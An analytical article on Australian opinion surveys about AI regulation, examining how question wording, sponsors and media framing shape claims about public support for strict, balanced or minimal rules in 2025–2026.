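Talbot Mills then asked those who chose the balanced approach which of the other two they leaned towards, "even if only slightly". It repeated the three-way question later in the August interview. The Safe AI Campaign also asked the three-way question and the follow-up in January 2026, in a survey of 2,010 adults.

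| | August 2025 | August 2025, asked again later | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 28% | 35% | 36% |
| Balanced | 61% | 57% | 53% |
| Minimal | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Unsure | 7% | 3% | 5% |
| Strict, including those who leaned that way | 64% | – | 69% |
| Minimal, including those who leaned that way | 26% | – | 22% |

The middle option had an advantage because it promised both protection and innovation and mentioned no drawback, while the strict option came with a warning about slower innovation. Few people would object to balance as such. In six online focus groups the foundation held in mid-2025, most participants favoured a balanced approach but had little idea what it might look like in practice. The 61% is therefore weak evidence of which rules people would accept.

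When Talbot Mills removed the middle option, about 59% of the people who had chosen it leaned towards strict rules and 36% towards minimal ones. The August survey can therefore equally support the headline that most Australians want balance or that almost two-thirds prefer strict rules to minimal ones. The foundation chose the first for Calabrese's article *Australians want a balanced approach to AI*. The campaign's 2026 summary gives both and presents the 69% as a sign that the public will default to caution if it lacks trust.

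The 28% is the share who wanted strict rules enough to pass over an attractive compromise, while the 64% also includes people who leaned only slightly towards strict rules. A government planning a law that would impose real costs on business should probably give more weight to the 28%.

### One survey, many majorities

Other questions in the August survey drew much larger majorities, with 87% supporting a requirement that companies test AI for safety before release, 86% agreeing that Australia needs clear laws on AI, and 82% supporting limits on the development and use of AI until safeguards are in place. The last measure sounds at least as tough as strict rules that slow innovation, which only 28% had chosen when first asked. At least 54% of respondents must therefore have supported the limits without having chosen strict rules.

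Respondents' answers weren't necessarily inconsistent. They judged each measure separately, with no downsides stated and no alternative offered, and people tend to agree with sensible-sounding proposals when surveys present them one at a time.

In another item, which offered two longer statements, 59% of respondents chose the one that described AI as a serious risk to jobs, creative industries and education that needed heavy regulation. Another 31% chose the one that described it as a useful and natural development and government involvement as something that would only stifle its massive benefits. Each statement combined a view of the technology with a view of government, so a person who thought AI very useful and also wanted heavy regulation had no suitable answer. The foundation's summary describes the 59% as supporting regulation even if it limited AI's potential benefits, but the statement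 they chose did not mention limiting benefits.

The sponsor's interest shows more in the choice of questions than in the answers. The foundation's report on the focus groups refers to "clear opportunities for Minderoo to articulate a role for the government". The August survey tested 15 policy measures, none of which would have loosened an existing rule, so it doesn't show whether Australians would accept, say, a legal exemption to attract an AI company. However, the foundation published the question wording along with the results, including the unhelpfully low 28%, so readers can check its claims.

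### More support for strict rules, but no more concern

Support for strict rules rose eight points between August and January. If these had been simple random samples, the 95% margin for the change would have been about 2.9 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise was only five points when people in the middle had to choose a side, so some of those who moved to the strict option would probably have leaned towards it in August.

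The Safe AI Campaign suggests that patience may be wearing thin. But the question's position alone could explain much of the increase in support for strict rules between the two surveys, if the January respondents had read more about AI's dangers before they reached it. Support rose almost as much within the August interview, by seven points, after respondents had spent longer on the subject. The January survey listed 17 dangers, up from 14 in August.

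In both of the campaign's surveys, 46% of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Support for strict rules can evidently rise without any increase in that share, so the Lowy Institute Poll's rise from 52% to 64% does not measure growing demand for regulation.

Young people's answers in August also show that opinions on AI's risks and benefits are only loosely connected to opinions on regulation. Among those under 30, 48% said the benefits outweighed the risks and 39% said the reverse, but 53% leaned towards strict rules and 35% towards minimal ones. Many people who are optimistic about AI want firm rules for it, perhaps because they expect rules to make it safe enough to enjoy.

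People who want rules don't necessarily trust the government to write them. In August, 35% named government among those they would trust most to develop fair and safe rules, 30% named an independent oversight committee, and 22% trusted nobody. The share who thought government should be most responsible for managing AI's risks fell from 42% to 38% by January, while support for strict rules grew.

### Polls by other organisations

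The Guardian's *Guardian Essential poll* (2025) found a smaller majority in the same month, with 54% of 1,034 Australians wanting more regulation of AI, compared with 48% for childcare and 44% for social media. The report doesn't give the exact question. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three points, so the majority is fairly secure but not large.

In the same poll, 21% of respondents said Australia had too little regulation in general, 29% said it had too much, and 50% said the balance was about right. A general preference for more regulation therefore can't explain the 54% result on AI. Many people who are content with the amount of regulation elsewhere seem to make an exception for AI.

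People need some idea of how much AI regulation already exists to judge whether there should be "more regulation", and many Australians don't have one. In the Minderoo Foundation's survey that month, 32% thought the government had put laws in place to manage AI's risks, 29% thought it had not, and 39% were unsure.

The Tech Policy Design Institute, a Canberra think tank that began at the Australian National University, found in 2026 that 85% of more than 2,300 people backed government oversight of AI. The sample was nationally representative, but the article reporting the result, *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin, 2026), doesn't give the question's wording. A person who thinks existing laws are adequate can support government oversight without wanting more regulation, so the gap between 54% and 85% need not mean that opinion moved 31 points in nine months.

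Johanna Weaver, the institute's co-founder and executive director, argued from the results that regulation is "the foundation for trust and adoption" rather than red tape. Some findings are less useful for policy than they look. For example, 49% preferred rules for particular sectors, such as health care or policing, "either on its own or combined with an overarching AI Act". Ministers had been arguing about whether to pass a general AI law, but this figure combines people who want one with people who don't.

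The institute also found that support for regulation was 39% higher among people who broadly understood AI than among those who knew little or nothing about it. It took this as evidence against the idea that alarm or unfamiliarity drives the demand for rules. The Minderoo figures complicate that interpretation. People under 30 were the most likely to say they knew a lot or a fair amount about AI, at 62%, against 20% of those aged 60 and over. Yet 79% of the older group leaned towards strict rules, 26 points more than the younger group. The figure was 53% among people who used AI and 79% among those who did not. Both sets of results could be right if people who know more are more willing to support some regulation, while people who know less prefer stricter rules when a survey makes them choose. Neither set shows that learning about AI changes people's views on regulation.

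### The policy debate in late 2026

By late 2026 the federal government was no longer debating whether to regulate AI. In *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, Middleton (2026) describes a government that had gone from notably cautious to openly enthusiastic about AI in two years while promising to protect the public. Some members of the governing Labor Party wanted minimal regulation and legal exemptions to attract leading AI companies, while others were far more wary. In a speech on 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese backed innovation, data centres and regulation, and announced a framework of AI standards.

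Other steps followed. *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, an article in the Lowy Institute's online magazine The Interpreter, mentions a new Office of AI. In September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet sought comments on AI training and large data centres through a consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026).

Advocates of almost any policy of this kind could claim the support of the 61% who chose a balanced approach. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, told Middleton that the government would succeed at both safety and opportunity or at neither, which is close to the wording of the survey's middle option. The Poll has no data on the points in dispute: how strict the standards should be, who should enforce them and what companies should get in return.

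In late November, the Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* reported that Foreign Minister Penny Wong planned a speech making AI a major foreign policy concern, comparable to the threat from nuclear weapons. The Poll result most relevant to that claim would be the 46% who called AI a critical threat, and it was already 20 months old.

### Who has cited the Poll, and for what

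The AI result received little attention when the Institute published the 2026 Poll in June. News reports led on Australians' views of the United States and China. Ikonomou's *US no longer viewed as Australia's most important ally*, for the news agency AAP, also covered submarines, nuclear weapons, migration and cultural diversity, but not AI. Xinhua's *Australians' trust in U.S. on global stage falls to record low* (2026) dealt only with the United States. Wang's *Australian public cooling on Trump’s US while thawing on China, survey finds* (2026), for the South China Morning Post, and The Star's *Australians lean toward China as trust in US dips* (2026) reported similar headline findings.

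The Institute itself gave AI a little more prominence. In the preface to Lyons-Jones's report, Michael Fullilove wrote that more than six in ten Australians say the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, which accurately reflects the 64% result. The statement comes just after war, cyberattacks, authoritarian governments and migration, which makes it part of a picture of an anxious country. The poll question supports that picture only loosely, since people can judge a technology more risky than useful without feeling anxious about it.

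The report's executive summary goes further, saying Australians are wary of "the growing deployment of artificial intelligence (AI) throughout the economy". The poll question was about AI's effects on society, not about whether Australian businesses should adopt it more slowly.

A news analysis on the real estate site Property Update cited the same 64% as evidence that Australians' fears include "the dangers of artificial intelligence". The figure is right, but "fears" is too strong, because a mild preference for the "risks" answer counts the same as strong fear.

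The Planning Institute of Australia (PIA), the professional body for town planners, came closest to drawing a lesson about how to govern. PIA's *What happens when Australian’s become more cautious about the future* (2026) correctly reports that "nearly two-thirds" of respondents think the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. It then says that questions about AI are often tied to accountability, trust and confidence in decision-making. That may well be true, and it matters to planners who might use AI to assess building applications, but the Poll had no questions about those things. The Minderoo survey, in which 85% wanted mandatory human oversight of sensitive decisions, would have supported PIA's point better.

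Xinhua made AI the headline in November. Its report gives the 65% accurately and keeps the word "potential", which other accounts drop. It also sets the result beside Pew's finding that 76% of Australians expect AI to reduce employment. These were separate surveys, and the Institute's question did not mention jobs, so the two results do not show that job losses explain the 65%.

Fullilove, PIA and Xinhua did not present the 64% figure as support for a particular law. They slightly overstated what it shows about the reasons for people's answers and the strength of their feelings. It would be a bigger mistake to claim that 64% of Australians want tougher rules, because someone who sees more risk than benefit might want a ban, a safety test, better enforcement of existing law or nothing at all. In the Minderoo survey, 35% agreed that it was too late to impose controls on AI, while 58% disagreed.

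### How much do people care?

In a caution to politicians when the 2025 Poll appeared, Sam Roggeveen, director of the Institute's International Security Program, argued that polls can show what people think but usually not how deeply they care, so a skilled politician will also look at how people behave. The 2025 Poll found that 83% wanted more goods made in Australia even if they cost more, but support like that did not save the country's car, clothing and footwear industries.

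Roggeveen's argument also applies to AI, though he wasn't writing about it. The Safe AI Campaign found in January 2026 that 58% of adults used AI at work or in their own time, and that 41% of those users did so at least daily. Even among users, 34% said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

Using AI is weaker evidence of shallow concern about it than buying a cheap imported shirt is of shallow support for Australian-made goods. The Poll asks about risks to society, and one person who gives up ChatGPT does almost nothing to reduce those. Someone could use it every day, because colleagues do or because it saves an hour, and sincerely want the government to restrain the companies behind it. Behaviour is a better test of claims about what people would do themselves. Lagonsin reported that 70% said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place. That prediction, much like a promise to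 buy Australian, deserves suspicion until rules exist and someone measures use before and after.

Evidence on priorities casts more doubt on the idea that the public is aroused about AI. Only one of the 2,004 respondents to the Minderoo survey mentioned AI when asked to name the key issue facing Australia in one word. Cost of living came first. The one-word format may understate concern, since a person worried about AI and work might write "jobs", but the result suggests that few voters would have chosen a government on its AI policy in August 2025. When asked directly, 69% called AI a very or moderately important issue, which put it seventh of ten technology-related and social issues, well behind digital privacy at 88%.

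Few people were following what the government did. In January 2026, weeks after ministers released a National AI Plan, 4% of respondents recalled seeing or hearing about any new federal plans or actions on AI. When asked about the plan and the government's AI Safety Institute by name, 9% had heard of at least one of them. Attention may have grown since, with the prime minister's speech and local opposition to data centres, but the Poll's repeated question could not show this.

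Roggeveen also asked whether polls merely repeat politicians' own views, because voters may follow leaders on subjects they know little about. The evidence suggests that Australians were not simply repeating the government's message on AI. The share who saw more risk than benefit rose by 12 points over roughly the same two years in which the government became more enthusiastic. People may have taken cues from others, including AI executives who warn about their own products.

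That gives ministers a reason to take the result seriously, but they need not treat it as an instruction. Roggeveen cites Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who told voters that a representative owes them judgement as well as hard work. A finding that most people see more risk than benefit leaves plenty of room for judgement, because it does not support one remedy over another.

A question that stated the drawbacks of regulation could leave less room for interpretation. Between 2008 and 2011, as Roggeveen notes, the Institute asked Australians how much extra they would pay for electricity to help solve climate change, and up to 41% said they would pay nothing. According to Property Update, 74% of respondents to the Institute's extra survey of May and June 2026 favoured spending some $20 billion over four years to enlarge the country's fuel reserves. A similar question on AI might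 be whether people would support compulsory safety tests if these delayed new medical tools by a year, or made the software they use at work more expensive.
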